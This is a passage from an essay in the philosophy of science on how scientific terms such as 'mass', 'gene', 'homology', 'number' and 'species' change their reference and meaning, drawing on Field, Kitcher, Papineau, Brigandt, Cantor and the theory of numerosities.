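This weakens Field's second step, but it also changes the meaning of "velocity". Newton thought that all clocks agree, so he never had to say which clock he meant. His word "velocity" might also partially denote two quantities, and reading it as distance divided by the body's own time is also a choice. Velocity in this sense can exceed the speed of light. For a body moving at 0.8c in the usual sense, γ is 5/3, so its velocity measured by its own time is 4/3 of c.

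Rest mass may still be the best single answer, since it allows both principles to be true together. But choosing it means reinterpreting a second word to fix the reference of the first. Field can reply that nothing in Newton's usage requires that reinterpretation either.

### Reference that varies with the occasion

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks Field was wrong to look for one account that covers every use of the word. In Kitcher's view, a word can refer to different things on different occasions, depending on what the speaker mainly intends.

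One of Kitcher's examples is the 18th-century chemist Joseph Priestley, who called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". Priestley believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, and he thought the new gas was air without it. His phrase referred to nothing when he meant "whatever remains after phlogiston leaves the air", because there is no phlogiston, but it referred to oxygen when he reported how it felt to breathe the gas he had made. A word's reference potential, in Kitcher's terms, is the whole range of ways in which its uses can pick something out. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) develops the idea into a general account of conceptual change.

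Under this approach, more of the Newtonians' statements about mass are true than under Field's. A physicist who meant "whatever must be multiplied by velocity to give momentum" referred to relativistic mass, while one who meant "the property a body keeps however it moves" referred to rest mass. Each could correctly state one of Newton's principles.

The approach works less well when a physicist uses both principles in one argument:

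- Momentum is mass times velocity.
- A body's mass doesn't change when it speeds up.
- So doubling its velocity doubles its momentum.

In relativity the conclusion is false, since momentum rises by a factor of about 2.4 between 0.3c and 0.6c. If "mass" refers to relativistic mass in the first line and to rest mass in the second, both premises are true, and the mistake is that the word changes its reference between them. But a physicist who argued like this would have meant to talk about the same thing throughout. On Field's account he did talk about the same thing, and his reasoning was valid. It led him to a false conclusion because no admissible assignment makes both premises true.

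Kitcher could answer that the physicist had two intentions and didn't know they conflicted. Kitcher would then need to say what "mass" referred to in such an argument, and partial denotation is a natural answer. His account is more convincing when a speaker has only one intention that matters.

### When imprecision does no harm

David Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that scientists usually don't need to define a term exactly before they use it, though the case of mass might suggest that they should. He sorts scientists' beliefs about a thing into those that definitely help define its name, those that definitely don't, and those whose status nobody has settled.

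Suppose the definition of "atom" certainly includes that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. Nobody has decided whether the definition also includes having a nucleus. "Atom" refers to the same things either way, because the particles that fit the agreed part do have nuclei.

According to Papineau, imprecision is harmless if the definite part of a definition picks out exactly one thing and that thing also fits the unsettled part. So it can do harm if the definite part fits several things or if nothing fits the full definition.

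Papineau gives mass as an example of harmful imprecision. He says that rest mass and relativistic mass both fit the original Newtonian definition, on which mass is proportional to the amount of matter, so physicists needed further criteria to choose between them. Strictly, neither fits that definition, as the heated iron shows. But his diagnosis works if the definition requires only that mass obey Newton's laws approximately at low speeds, because both then qualify. If it requires mass to obey all those laws exactly, neither qualifies. Mass can therefore illustrate either kind of harm, depending on how much of Newton's theory is part of the definition.

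An imprecise word can also be harmless at first and cause problems later. Leaving "mass" imprecise made no practical difference until physicists began studying very fast particles. To predict the paths of electrons moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, they had to say which quantity they meant.

Papineau doubts that there is generally an objective reason to refine a word in one direction rather than another. He compares "electricity" with "caloric", an old word for heat. Scientists once thought that both words referred to fluids. After finding that neither did, they kept "electricity" but dropped "caloric". Papineau suspects that such decisions depend on whether theorists want to appear to continue a tradition or break with it. The later history of "mass" suggests that there can also be good practical reasons for a choice, even when past usage doesn't settle it.

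### How rest mass got the word back

Relativistic mass was at first called simply "mass". Hendrik Lorentz introduced masses that increase with speed in 1899, and Henri Poincaré's work of 1900 implied that a pulse of light with energy E has mass E/c². According to Okun's *The Concept of Mass* (1989), Richard Tolman insisted in 1912 that the mass of a body was γm. Wolfgang Pauli kept this usage in his influential 1921 account of relativity. Physicists who followed it called m the "rest mass" and wrote it as m₀.

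Okun says in a later paper that calling relativistic mass simply "mass" could be justified at the time by a wish to preserve what mass did in Newtonian physics, above all as a measure of inertia. The physicist Strassler similarly explains on his website that relativistic mass appeals to people because it seems to leave Newton's equations unchanged. The physicists who gave it the plain name were in effect following the function rule, which gives the old word to the successor that serves the old function.

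But relativistic mass fills only part of that role. Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* still defends it, arguing that mass measures resistance to acceleration and that this resistance increases with speed. The resistance does increase, but it also depends on the direction of the force, so no single number can measure it.

Energy also does everything that relativistic mass can do. The two differ only by the constant factor c², so momentum can be written as Ev/c² without mentioning relativistic mass. Energy also explains why fast particles are hard to accelerate further, since a particle with any rest mass would need infinite energy to reach the speed of light. Physicists therefore didn't need a second name for the same quantity, whereas they did need one for the quantity on which all observers agree. They obtain it from energy and momentum (p) with this formula:

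m²c⁴ = E² − p²c²

For the 1 kg body, in units where mc² is 1, the energy is 1.25 and pc is 0.75. Their squares, 1.5625 and 0.5625, differ by 1. An observer who sees the body moving at another speed will find different values for energy and pc, but their squares will still differ by 1.

Rest mass is especially useful in particle physics, where researchers list one mass for each kind of particle and want it to hold at every speed. Okun credits Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz's 1940 textbook with the first consistent use of "mass" for rest mass alone. He says particle physicists had used the word this way since Richard Feynman introduced his diagrams of particle interactions in 1949. Einstein had also come to favour this usage by 1948. In a letter that year, he advised against introducing the mass of a moving body, which he thought could not be clearly defined, and recommended using momentum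 and energy instead.

On Field's account, physicists who use "mass" only for rest mass have narrowed what the word denotes, a change he calls denotational refinement. They have good reasons for this, but those reasons don't show that Newton meant rest mass all along. "Mass" now refers to the quantity all observers agree on, and energy has replaced relativistic mass in the momentum law.

The older usage lasted longer outside research. In 1987 Okun served on a committee judging more than a dozen physics textbooks for Soviet secondary schools, all of which taught that mass increases with speed. Other members had never heard of his preferred equation, E₀ = mc², in which E₀ is the energy of a body at rest. One suggested that he explain it in a journal for physics teachers, but the editors didn't want an article on relativity that left out E = mc².

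## Gene and homology: the goal of a concept as a guide to its successors

Physicists had good reasons to give the word "mass" to rest mass, whatever Newton had meant by it. The philosopher Ingo Brigandt, in *The epistemic goal of a concept* (2010), tries to explain how a change of meaning like this can be reasonable. He proposes that scientists have a goal in using a concept, and that they have good reason to adopt a new definition if it helps them reach it. This is close to the function rule, but that rule is about which successor gets the word, while Brigandt asks whether biologists were right to change what a word meant.

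### Three components of a concept

Brigandt divides the content of a scientific concept into three components. The examples here are from genetics around 1930.

1. **Reference** is what the word stands for. "Gene" stood for units at particular places on the chromosomes, which parents pass to their offspring and which make a difference to traits such as eye colour.
2. **Inferential role** is the set of inferences and explanations that scientists draw with the concept and that account for its success. Very roughly, it is the definition, together with the main ways of finding the thing. For "gene" it included the rules by which genes pass from parents to offspring, and the breeding experiments that geneticists used to detect them.
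3. **Epistemic goal** is the kind of inference, explanation or discovery that scientists want the concept to support. For "gene" it was the prediction of patterns of inheritance.

The inferential role of the gene concept consists of beliefs about genes, while its goal is something geneticists value. A concept may not yet do what scientists want from it. For example, some geneticists before 1920 assumed that each gene controls one trait and each trait depends on one gene, which is false and led to poor predictions.

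A concept's "function" may mean what it does or what it is for. In *The Dynamics of Scientific Concepts*, Brigandt distinguishes the two, treating what a concept does as its inferential role and what it is for as its goal.

Brigandt holds that when a concept's goal is stable, a change in its inferential role is rational if the new role meets the goal better than the old one did. A change in reference is rational if it results from a rational change in inferential role. New knowledge alone doesn't explain a new definition, since geneticists learn things about genes every day without redefining the word. Kitcher's account of reference potential describes which new ways of picking out genes biologists adopted, but in Brigandt's view it doesn't explain why they were right to adopt them.

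Brigandt applies the idea that a concept has a goal of its own to central concepts, at least in biology, whose meaning has changed. He doesn't claim that every concept has such a goal.

### From inheritance to molecular products

The classical gene concept took shape in the early 20th century. Suppose two pea plants each carry a purple and a white version of the gene for flower color, and one purple version is enough to make the flowers purple. Each parent passes on either version with equal probability. A quarter of the offspring will therefore get two white versions and have white flowers, and the rest will have purple flowers.

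This prediction can be made without knowing what a gene is made of. Classical geneticists disagreed about that, and most of their guesses turned out to be wrong, so Brigandt leaves them out of the concept's inferential role. Classical geneticists also didn't know how a gene produces its effect, and could say only that a genetic difference between two otherwise identical individuals leads to a certain difference in their traits.

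Later biologists filled this gap. In 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum proposed, from experiments on microorganisms, that each gene's main effect is to produce one enzyme. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. By 1957 Seymour Benzer's work had shown that a mutation can alter a single chemical unit within a gene, and that chromosomes can exchange material in the middle of a gene.

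By the 1970s biologists had a molecular gene concept. They often identified a gene with an open reading frame, a stretch of DNA between a start signal and a stop signal. A promoter, the sequence where the cell begins copying, comes before it. The cell copies the DNA into RNA and translates the RNA into a protein. The goal of this concept is to explain how genes bring about their molecular products.

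The classical and molecular concepts of the gene don't refer to exactly the same things. Classical studies in the 1970s suggested that a region of the fruit fly's chromosomes called achaete-scute contained five genes. In the 1980s molecular biologists found four genes there, which accounted for everything the classical geneticists had observed. Both counts may be correct, because classical geneticists distinguished genes by their effects on the fly, while molecular biologists distinguish them by the structures that code for products. The philosopher Marcel Weber says that the reference of "gene" has been "floating" from one category to another that overlaps with it.

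Brigandt (2004), in *The Role a Concept Plays in Science*, still held that the molecular concept refers to the same entities as its predecessor. He had reversed this view by 2010, but both times he considered the molecular concept an advance. This is consistent because he considered it an advance for letting biologists give explanations they couldn't give before.

The classical concept also survived. Population geneticists still use it, and molecular biologists used both concepts together when they first located and sequenced genes.

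### When the goal changes too

The rule for a stable goal doesn't cover this case, because biologists stopped using "gene" mainly to predict inheritance and began using it to explain what happens inside cells. Brigandt therefore breaks the history into smaller steps:

1. Classical geneticists thought of genes as units of mutation, recombination and function, since all three are needed to produce patterns of inheritance.
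2. In the 1940s and 1950s they learned what genes are made of and what single genes do. This was relevant to genes as units of function, which was one aspect of their goal, so they had good reason to include it in the concept.
3. They then concentrated on function and largely gave up trying to explain patterns of inheritance. They had already explained these adequately, and they had to understand function in order to explain cells and development.
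4. The discoveries of the 1960s and 1970s served this narrower goal, and the molecular concept was the result.

Brigandt judges each change by the goal biologists had just before it. Judging the early changes by the final goal would beg the question, since nobody had that goal yet.

The second step is the weakest. A geneticist can predict the colours of pea flowers without knowing which enzyme the gene produces. Brigandt first describes the classical goal as predicting inheritance, and brings in the physiological effects of genes only when he needs a bridge to the molecular concept. Classical geneticists did think of genes as units of function, but this doesn't show that they needed to understand the function to reach their goal.

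A series of reasonable steps can also lead to a concept that serves the original goal badly. For example, biologists might give each of three successive definitions one score out of ten for how well it helps them predict inheritance and another for how well it helps them explain gene products. They might at first give prediction 80% of the weight and later weigh the two equally.

| | Prediction | Explanation | Total by the original goal (80:20) | Total by the later goal (50:50) |
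|---|---|---|---|---|
| First definition | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Second definition | 8 | 6 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Third definition | 5 | 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The second definition serves the original goal better than the first does. Biologists then change their goal, and the third definition serves the new goal better than the second does. Both changes of definition pass Brigandt's test, yet the third definition serves the original goal worse than the first did.

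Brigandt could accept this, since he doesn't claim that the molecular concept is better for predicting inheritance. The loss did little harm in genetics because biologists who wanted such predictions could keep using the classical concept. The loss would matter more if adopting a new definition meant giving up the old one.

### Counting genes

In the 1970s biologists assumed that each gene makes one product and each product comes from one gene. They later found many exceptions, especially in organisms whose cells have a nucleus. After copying a stretch of DNA into RNA, the cell cuts out some segments and joins the rest. In alternative splicing, it joins different segments on different occasions, so one stretch of DNA can yield several proteins. In trans-splicing, it joins RNA copied from separate stretches of DNA, which may be on different chromosomes, and makes a single protein from the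 result.

Suppose that stretch A yields two proteins by alternative splicing, while stretches B and C together yield one protein by trans-splicing. Two biologists could count the genes as follows:

| | One gene for each stretch the cell copies as a unit | One gene for each protein |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch A | one gene with two products | two genes that overlap |
| Stretches B and C | two genes that work together | one gene in two places |
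| Total | 3 | 3 |

Both biologists find three genes, but they don't agree about any of them.

A researcher who studies RNA has reason to count the first way, since each stretch corresponds to one initial RNA copy. A protein chemist may prefer the second way. Some geneticists count two pieces of DNA as separate genes only if each has its own promoter, and some consider how chemically different the products are.

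According to Brigandt, molecular biologists still share the general goal of explaining how DNA codes for products. This goal gave them good reason to stop defining genes as open reading frames once they knew that a protein could come from part of a reading frame or from several. But they pursue more specific versions of the goal, and no single definition suits every version. They can usually understand each other because the context shows which criterion a colleague is using, and because the categories overlap a great deal.

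A few biologists and philosophers have suggested doing without the gene concept. Researchers already have narrower terms, such as "exon" for a segment that the cell keeps when it splices RNA. Brigandt replies that biologists also need to communicate across different kinds of research, which would be difficult if every term fitted only one experimental context. He allows that future biologists may find something better. His reply works well for general statements about genes but less well for counts, because a reader learns little from "this region contains three genes" unless she knows how the writer distinguished them.

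### Homology before and after Darwin

The anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue in 1843 as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper are homologous, although they have different functions. Biologists call structures with the same function analogous, and some analogous structures, such as a bird's wing and an insect's wing, are not homologous.

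Anatomists used the concept of homology before Darwin's theory of evolution. They recognised homologous structures by their position relative to neighbouring parts and by the tissue they grow from in the embryo. They disagreed about why such structures exist. Some thought that the same laws of development govern different species, and others appealed to an abstract body plan, perhaps in the mind of God. After Darwin, biologists came to define structures in two species as homologous if both derive from the same structure in a common ancestor.

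In Brigandt's view, biologists both before and after Darwin wanted to describe the anatomy of many species systematically and to classify species by what they called natural affinities. He argues that the new definition of homology, based on common ancestry, served both goals better. Common ancestry explains why homologies, unlike analogies, are a guide to how closely species are related. Biologists could also use it to settle disputes about particular structures.

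Brigandt has therefore claimed that Darwin's theory brought a new definition of homology but not a new concept. He is more cautious in *The Dynamics of Scientific Concepts*, where he says there is no unique way to count concepts, because any of the three components can change while the others stay the same. The important point for him is that biologists had good reason to change the definition, whether or not the result is called a new concept.

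In 1870 the zoologist E. Ray Lankester used "homogeny" for sameness due to common ancestry, to distinguish it from the older idea of homology (mentioned in a note in Brigandt 2003, *Homology in Comparative, Molecular, and Evolutionary Developmental Biology*). Biologists instead came to use "homology" for what he called homogeny. This agrees with the function rule, since the new concept served the same purpose as the old one.

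Ronald Brady disputes that the new definition did this work better. In *Pattern Description, Process Explanation, and the History of the Morphological Sciences*, he argues that no major accomplishment in the study of form was based on Darwin's explanation, and that biologists must keep describing structures separate from explaining them. In *Explanation, Description, and the Meaning of ‛Transformation’ in Taxonomic Evidence*, he says Darwin himself confused the two. Some of Brigandt's own evidence supports this objection. Owen had a unified account of the vertebrate skeleton ten years before Darwin published, and today's anatomists still use many of the old criteria. Brigandt's claim is more convincing for classification, where common ancestry gave biologists a clear account of the "affinities" they had been looking for.

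Biologists also narrowed the concept after Darwin. Earlier anatomists had recognised homology within a single body, and Owen treated the vertebrae of one animal as versions of an ideal vertebra. The new definition did not obviously cover such cases, because vertebrates did not inherit their many vertebrae from an ancestor with only one. Brigandt can explain why most evolutionary biologists ignored these cases, since they don't help anyone compare species. But if a concept is identified by what it applies to, the change is a reason to doubt that the concept stayed the same.

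### Three fields, three concepts of homology

In the second half of the 20th century, biologists in newer fields began using the word for other goals. Brigandt compares this to adaptive radiation, in which a species spreads into new habitats and its descendants adapt to each of them.

Comparative and evolutionary biologists still define homology by common ancestry. If a structure in one species has a property, the homologous structure in another species probably has it too. Neuroanatomists can therefore describe the epithalamus, a part of the brain, for vertebrates in general. Evolutionary biologists also use the concept to trace a structure through many generations before they explain how natural selection modified it.

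Evolutionary developmental biologists study how changes in the growth of embryos contribute to evolution. They want to explain why the same structure forms again in each generation, and sometimes several times in one body. Common ancestry doesn't tell them how an embryo builds an arm, so they look for a definition of homology in terms of development, which has proved difficult to find. The biologist Louise Roth proposed that homologous structures must share a developmental pathway, but she gave up the requirement because of counterexamples. Among closely related frogs, for instance, the lens of the eye needs a signal from neighbouring tissue to develop in some species but not in others. *The importance of homology* (Brigandt and Griffiths, 2007) makes the general point that homologous structures can develop from genes that are not homologous, and that structures that are not homologous can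 develop from homologous genes.

Most molecular biologists use "homology" for the similarity of DNA or protein sequences, whatever its origin. They may say that two genes are 65% homologous if 65% of their aligned units match. Their goal is discovery. For example, all proteins with a sequence called a homeodomain bind to DNA, so a biologist who finds one in an unfamiliar protein can infer what the protein does and choose experiments accordingly. Molecular biologists who study how molecules evolve instead define homology by ancestry.

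The three concepts apply to some cases as follows:

| | Comparative and evolutionary biology | Evolutionary developmental biology | Most of molecular biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arm and bat wing | homologous | homologous | not covered |
| Front and hind limb of one animal | not homologous | homologous | not covered |
| Two genes of separate origin with 65% of their units the same | not homologous | not homologous | 65% homologous |

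Comparative biologists don't count an animal's front and hind limbs as homologous, because they compare different species. Developmental biologists do, because they want to know whether the embryo uses the same genes or processes to build both. Molecular biologists would compare the sequences of genes active in the two limbs, not the limbs themselves.

Brigandt uses this case in *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* (2005) to argue against theories on which samples and descriptions determine what a word refers to. Comparative and developmental biologists can both point to arms and bat wings as samples, and both agree that homologues are the building blocks of organisms. They still disagree about whether front and hind limbs are homologous, so he concludes that a concept's purpose also helps to determine its reference. A defender of such theories might answer that comparative biologists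 use front and hind limbs as examples of what is not homologous. Brigandt replies that their concept already excluded such cases before they began to reject them explicitly.

But the definition by common ancestry excludes the limbs by itself. A biologist's purpose may explain why she chose that definition, and the definition determines what the word applies to. Brigandt's 2010 account fits this better, because on that account a concept's inferential role and the facts determine its reference, and the goal affects reference by giving scientists reason to change that role.

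### How to identify a goal

Brigandt says that ascribing a goal to a concept is justified if it helps explain how scientists use the term and why that use changes. He adds that philosophers need to ascribe a specific goal only where there is a change or variation to explain. This risks circularity, because a historian could pick the goal that makes a change look reasonable and then conclude that the change was reasonable. The same problem arose with jade, where someone who knew which stones people call jade could describe the concept's purpose to fit.

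The historian can avoid this by using evidence of the goal from before the change. Taxonomists were looking for natural affinities before Darwin offered an explanation of them, so there is such evidence for the goal of classification. The classical geneticists' breeding experiments likewise show that they were trying to predict inheritance. There is less independent evidence that understanding the physiological effects of genes was part of the same goal.

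Some philosophers will object that a goal is not part of a concept's content, since two geneticists can make the same true statement about a gene even if one wants to predict inheritance and the other to explain a disease. Brigandt grants that the goal is not part of what a sentence says. He counts it as content because it explains why meanings change, and he offers the three components mainly as a guide to studying concepts. In *Natural kinds and concepts*, he defends his account by arguing that it is fruitful for explaining what interests philosophers. This is a good argument for studying goals, but it doesn't show that they belong to concepts, because a historian could give the same explanations by ascribing the goals to the scientists. Whether the goals belong to concepts or to scientists, they can help explain which successors biologists adopted.

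### Whether a goal can choose a successor

Brigandt's rule compares a new definition only with the old one, so if two rival definitions both meet the goal better than the old one, adopting either is reasonable. A stronger rule could require scientists to adopt the definition that meets the goal best, but this would help only if they agreed on a sufficiently specific goal. The general goal of explaining how DNA codes for products doesn't favour either way of counting genes. More specific goals do favour one, but RNA researchers and protein chemists have different specific goals.

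A concept's goal doesn't always determine what the word applies to. An evolutionary novelty is a structure that none of a group's ancestors had, such as the vertebrate jaw or bird feathers. Biologists disagree about how to define novelty because every new structure develops from something older. Brigandt follows the philosopher Alan Love in thinking that the concept's main purpose is to set a problem, the origin of new structures, for biologists in several fields to solve together. They can work on how feathers evolved without first agreeing on which structures are novelties.

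Each of the three goals for homology favours a different concept, and none entitles its concept to the word. Brigandt says he isn't trying to decide which concept is best, but biologists have been less neutral. In 1987 a group of them criticised the use of "homology" for mere similarity of sequences, and in 2005 Joel Cracraft rejected the developmental approach from the standpoint of comparative biology. Brigandt suggests that misunderstandings are likely when scientists don't realise that colleagues in another field have a different purpose, or when they insist that their own purpose is the real one.

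Molecular biologists may still have a practical reason to give up the word "homology". If they said that two genes were 65% similar, they could draw all the same conclusions about what the genes do and which experiments to try. Comparative biologists have no everyday word that would replace "homology" as easily. This argument is about how hard it is to change words, though, and it would hold even if both goals were equally important.

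## Number and species: words that served several purposes at once

"Homology" came to serve three goals because biologists in new fields took up the word for their own work. "Number", by contrast, has served two purposes for as long as people have counted. Somebody who counts seven chairs learns both how many there are and that the last one is seventh. For finite collections the two answers always agree. For infinite collections they don't always agree, and mathematicians can say exactly where and why. "Species" has also served more than one purpose, but its purposes coincide only roughly.

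### Size and place

A cardinal number says how many things a collection contains. Two collections have the same cardinal if someone can match their members one to one, with none left over. An ordinal number describes things arranged in a line, or strictly, a line in which every selection of items has a first member. Two lines have the same ordinal if someone can match their items one to one, with none left over, and keep the order.

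Suppose five books stand on a shelf. Swapping two neighbours changes their order but leaves the same five places filled. A series of such swaps can produce any order of the books, so the last book always stands in fifth place. The same reasoning works for any finite collection, so people who count finite things never have to say whether they mean size or place.

The line 0, 1, 2, 3, … has the same cardinal as the line 0, 1, 2, 3, …, ★, which has a star after all the numbers. Matching the second line's star with the first line's 0, its 0 with 1, its 1 with 2, and so on gives every item in each line exactly one partner. But the lines have different ordinals, because no such matching can keep the order. It would have to pair the star with a number in the first line, and infinitely many items come before the star, while only finitely many come before any number. Mathematicians write ℵ₀ (aleph-null)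 for the cardinal of both lines, ω (omega) for the ordinal of the first and ω + 1 for the ordinal of the second.

The star isn't essential. Moving 0 from the front to the end gives 1, 2, 3, …, 0, which is the same collection but has the ordinal ω + 1. The argument about the books fails here because no series of swaps gets 0 to the end. Even after a million swaps, infinitely many numbers still come after 0.

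Even addition works differently for ordinals and cardinals. Putting a star before 0, 1, 2, … gives a sequence that still has ordinal ω, so 1 + ω equals ω, but putting the star after all the numbers gives ω + 1, which is larger. Order makes no difference when adding cardinals, and ℵ₀ + 1 and 1 + ℵ₀ both equal ℵ₀.

In 1883 Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, distinguished a set's *Anzahl* from its "power". In a passage translated in The Logic Museum's *Cantor's Philosophical Writing*, he wrote that a finite set has the same *Anzahl* in whatever order its elements are taken, while the *Anzahl* of an infinite set generally changes with the order. A set's power does not depend on the order. *Anzahl* is the everyday German word for how many things there are, and Cantor gave it to the successor concept now called an ordinal. He later renamed powers "cardinal numbers". Parker's *Set Size and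 the Part-Whole Principle* interprets the new name as reflecting Cantor's later view that power, the other successor, was the correct analysis of the ordinary notion of how many. Mathematicians now use "number" for both, as "ordinal number" and "cardinal number".

### The even numbers

Separating size from place doesn't settle everything, because people rely on two principles when they compare sizes:

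- **One-to-one matching.** Two collections are equal in size exactly when someone can match their members one to one.
- **Part and whole.** If one collection is only part of another, it is smaller.

Both hold for finite collections, but together they lead to a contradiction about the even numbers:

1. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, since 1, 3, 5 and so on are missing. By the second principle there are fewer of them.
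2. Each whole number n has a partner among the even numbers, namely 2n, and no even number is left over. By the first principle there are equally many.
3. So the collection of even numbers is both smaller than the collection of whole numbers and equal to it.

Galileo published a version with square numbers in 1638 and concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" don't apply to infinite collections. *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Mancosu, 2009) describes others who were willing to compare them. In the ninth century, Thabit ibn Qurra held that the even numbers are half of all numbers and the multiples of three are a third, apparently because one number in every three is a multiple of three. In the 19th century, Bernard Bolzano knew that an infinite collection can be matched one to one with a part of itself, but he refused to infer that the two are equal in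 size.

Cantor kept the matching principle and weakened the part-whole principle, so that a part can't be larger than the whole but may equal it. But he still wrote in 1887–88 that the whole numbers have "more reality" than the even numbers, though the same cardinal number, and that these claims don't conflict if one distinguishes reality from number. Mancosu points out that Cantor never suggested anyone could measure this extra reality.

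Before Cantor, people who asked how many even numbers there are had inherited both principles from counting finite collections. As with Newton's two principles about mass, past use of the word "number" didn't determine which principle to give up.

### Was Cantor's choice inevitable?

In 1947 the logician Kurt Gödel argued that there was hardly any choice:

1. Whatever "number" means for infinite collections, the number of objects in a collection shouldn't change when someone alters only their properties or their relations to each other, such as their colours or positions.
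2. If two collections of physical objects match one to one, someone could in theory alter each object in the first until it was just like its partner in the second.
3. The first collection would then be indistinguishable from the second, so it would have the same number.
4. The alterations didn't change its number, so the two collections had the same number all along.

Mancosu replies that the first step already assumes Cantor's answer. The step is harmless for finite collections, but anyone who thinks the size of an infinite collection depends partly on how its members are grouped has no reason to accept it. Parker had also objected that Gödel appeals to one strong intuition and ignores an equally strong one about parts and wholes.

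These replies would be less convincing if nobody could build a consistent theory on the part-whole principle. Vieri Benci and Mauro Di Nasso did so in 2003, developing an idea that Benci had published in 1995. They call their measure of size numerosity. For collections of whole numbers it works roughly like this:

1. Put each number in a box with that number on it, so that 7 goes into box 7.
2. For each box, count how many members of the collection are in that box and all the earlier ones. These running totals are finite, so nobody disputes them.
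3. Compare the running totals of two collections. If they agree at a "large" set of boxes, the collections have the same numerosity. If one total is lower at a large set of boxes, that collection has the smaller numerosity.

The running totals begin as follows:

| Up to box | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Even numbers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
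| Odd numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

From box 1 onwards, the total for the even numbers is below the total for the whole numbers, so there are fewer even numbers than whole numbers, as the part-whole principle requires. The totals for the even and odd numbers add up to the total for the whole numbers, and their numerosities add up to the numerosity of the whole numbers.

The theory defines "large" exactly by using an ultrafilter, which sorts every set of boxes into large or not large. For any set of boxes, either that set or the set of all the other boxes is large, but never both. Any set that includes a large set is large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. No finite set is large. Benci and Di Nasso need a special kind of ultrafilter, called selective or Ramsey.

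Galileo's squares also get a definite size. There are 10 positive squares up to 100 and 1,000 up to a million, so there are about √n up to n. Błaszczyk, in *Galileo’s paradox and numerosities*, shows that the infinite case follows the same pattern. If the natural numbers have numerosity α, the numerosity of the squares is the whole-number part of √α, which is less than α.

Numerosities also follow the ordinary laws of arithmetic more closely than either of Cantor's kinds of number, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities*. The order of addition never matters, and removing one item from a collection always reduces its numerosity by one.

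Mancosu uses this against Philip Kitcher, who argued in a 1984 book that it was rational to adopt Cantor's extension of number but not Bolzano's. One of Kitcher's reasons was that only Cantor's produced counterparts to the laws of finite arithmetic. This reason fails because numerosities keep more of those laws than cardinals do. Kitcher's better reason was that cardinals are useful to mathematicians. For example, Cantor's results explain why most real numbers are not roots of polynomial equations with rational coefficients. Mancosu doesn't claim that numerosities are comparably fruitful, though the encyclopedia mentions applications to number theory and probability. Adopting Cantor's extension therefore wasn't inevitable, but mathematicians had good reason to do so.

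### The price of the part-whole principle

Whether there are more even numbers than odd numbers depends on the choice of ultrafilter. In the running totals, the even numbers are one ahead at boxes 0, 2 and 4, while the two totals are equal at boxes 1, 3 and 5. If the ultrafilter makes the set of even boxes large, there is one more even number than there are odd numbers, and the numerosity of all the whole numbers is odd. If it makes the set of odd boxes large, there are equally many of each, and the numerosity of the whole numbers is even. This is a difficulty because nothing in the ordinary idea of number favours either ultrafilter. Mancosu grants that the theory may discriminate too much, and notes that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove that a selective ultrafilter exists.

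Parker argues that something like this will affect any theory that keeps the part-whole principle. The collection 1, 2, 3, … is just 0, 1, 2, … moved one step along the number line, with every distance between neighbours unchanged. But it is also a proper part of the original collection, so the principle implies that it is smaller. In Parker's view, a theory of this kind must either leave some very simple comparisons undecided or decide them arbitrarily. He objects that arbitrary verdicts are misleading because they look just like the well-motivated ones that appear alongside them, though he doesn't call such theories false.

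A supporter of numerosities can answer the point about moving the collection as Mancosu answered Gödel, by denying that size must stay the same under every rearrangement. The dependence on the ultrafilter is harder to dismiss. *Counting Sets with Surnatural Numbers* (2023) adds some evidence for Parker's worry. It describes Trlifajová's theory, which is also built on the part-whole principle and mostly agrees with Benci's, but gives a strikingly different size for the set of rational numbers.

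The three successors give these answers, where α is the numerosity of the whole numbers:

| Collection, in the order shown | Cardinal | Ordinal | Numerosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ℵ₀ | ω | α |
| 1, 2, 3, …, 0 | ℵ₀ | ω + 1 | α |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ℵ₀ | ω | α − 1 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, … | ℵ₀ | ω | α/2 or (α + 1)/2, depending on the ultrafilter |

Moving 0 to the end changes only the ordinal, and removing it changes only the numerosity. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) treats cardinality and numerosity as equally correct because each represents a different aspect of the intuitive idea of size. The table supports this, although only its cardinals and ordinals are free of arbitrary choices.

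### Two concepts of species

Biologists also use "species" for several purposes. Ernst Mayr championed the interbreeding concept, which defines a species as a group of organisms that breed with each other and produce fertile offspring. The common-descent concept, which goes back to Willi Hennig, defines species by shared ancestry.

The interbreeding concept helps explain how sexual organisms evolve. A helpful mutation can spread through a population whose members breed with each other, but it usually can't cross into a population they don't breed with. Breeding within the group also helps keep it distinct over many generations. The common-descent concept helps reconstruct the history of life, and it applies more widely because every organism has ancestors.

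For many familiar animals, the two concepts give the same groups, since animals that breed with each other also share recent ancestors. The interbreeding concept is harder to apply to asexual organisms, such as bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, and some kinds of whiptail lizard, which consist entirely of females that produce young without mating. Taken strictly, the concept either excludes these organisms from every species or makes each individual its own species, and neither result is useful to people who study them.

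Biologists could respond by defining species by common descent alone, but that classification wouldn't record which organisms breed with each other, and breeding has been a major force in the evolution of many organisms. Ancestry alone also doesn't determine where one species ends and the next begins. All bacteria share an ancestor, so biologists need another criterion to decide how much shared history places two bacteria in the same species.

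The swapping argument shows that size and place must agree for every finite collection, whereas interbreeding and common descent agree only where organisms happen to reproduce in a certain way.

### Why scientific concepts fragment

Henry Taylor and Peter Vickers, two philosophers of science, think that most scientific concepts can be expected to go the way of "species". They call a concept fragmented if people once assumed that its name had a single meaning, later found several meanings with none privileged, and now use different definitions for different theoretical work. Their examples include acid, health, memory and scientific explanation. They describe a process in three steps that is enough to produce this result:

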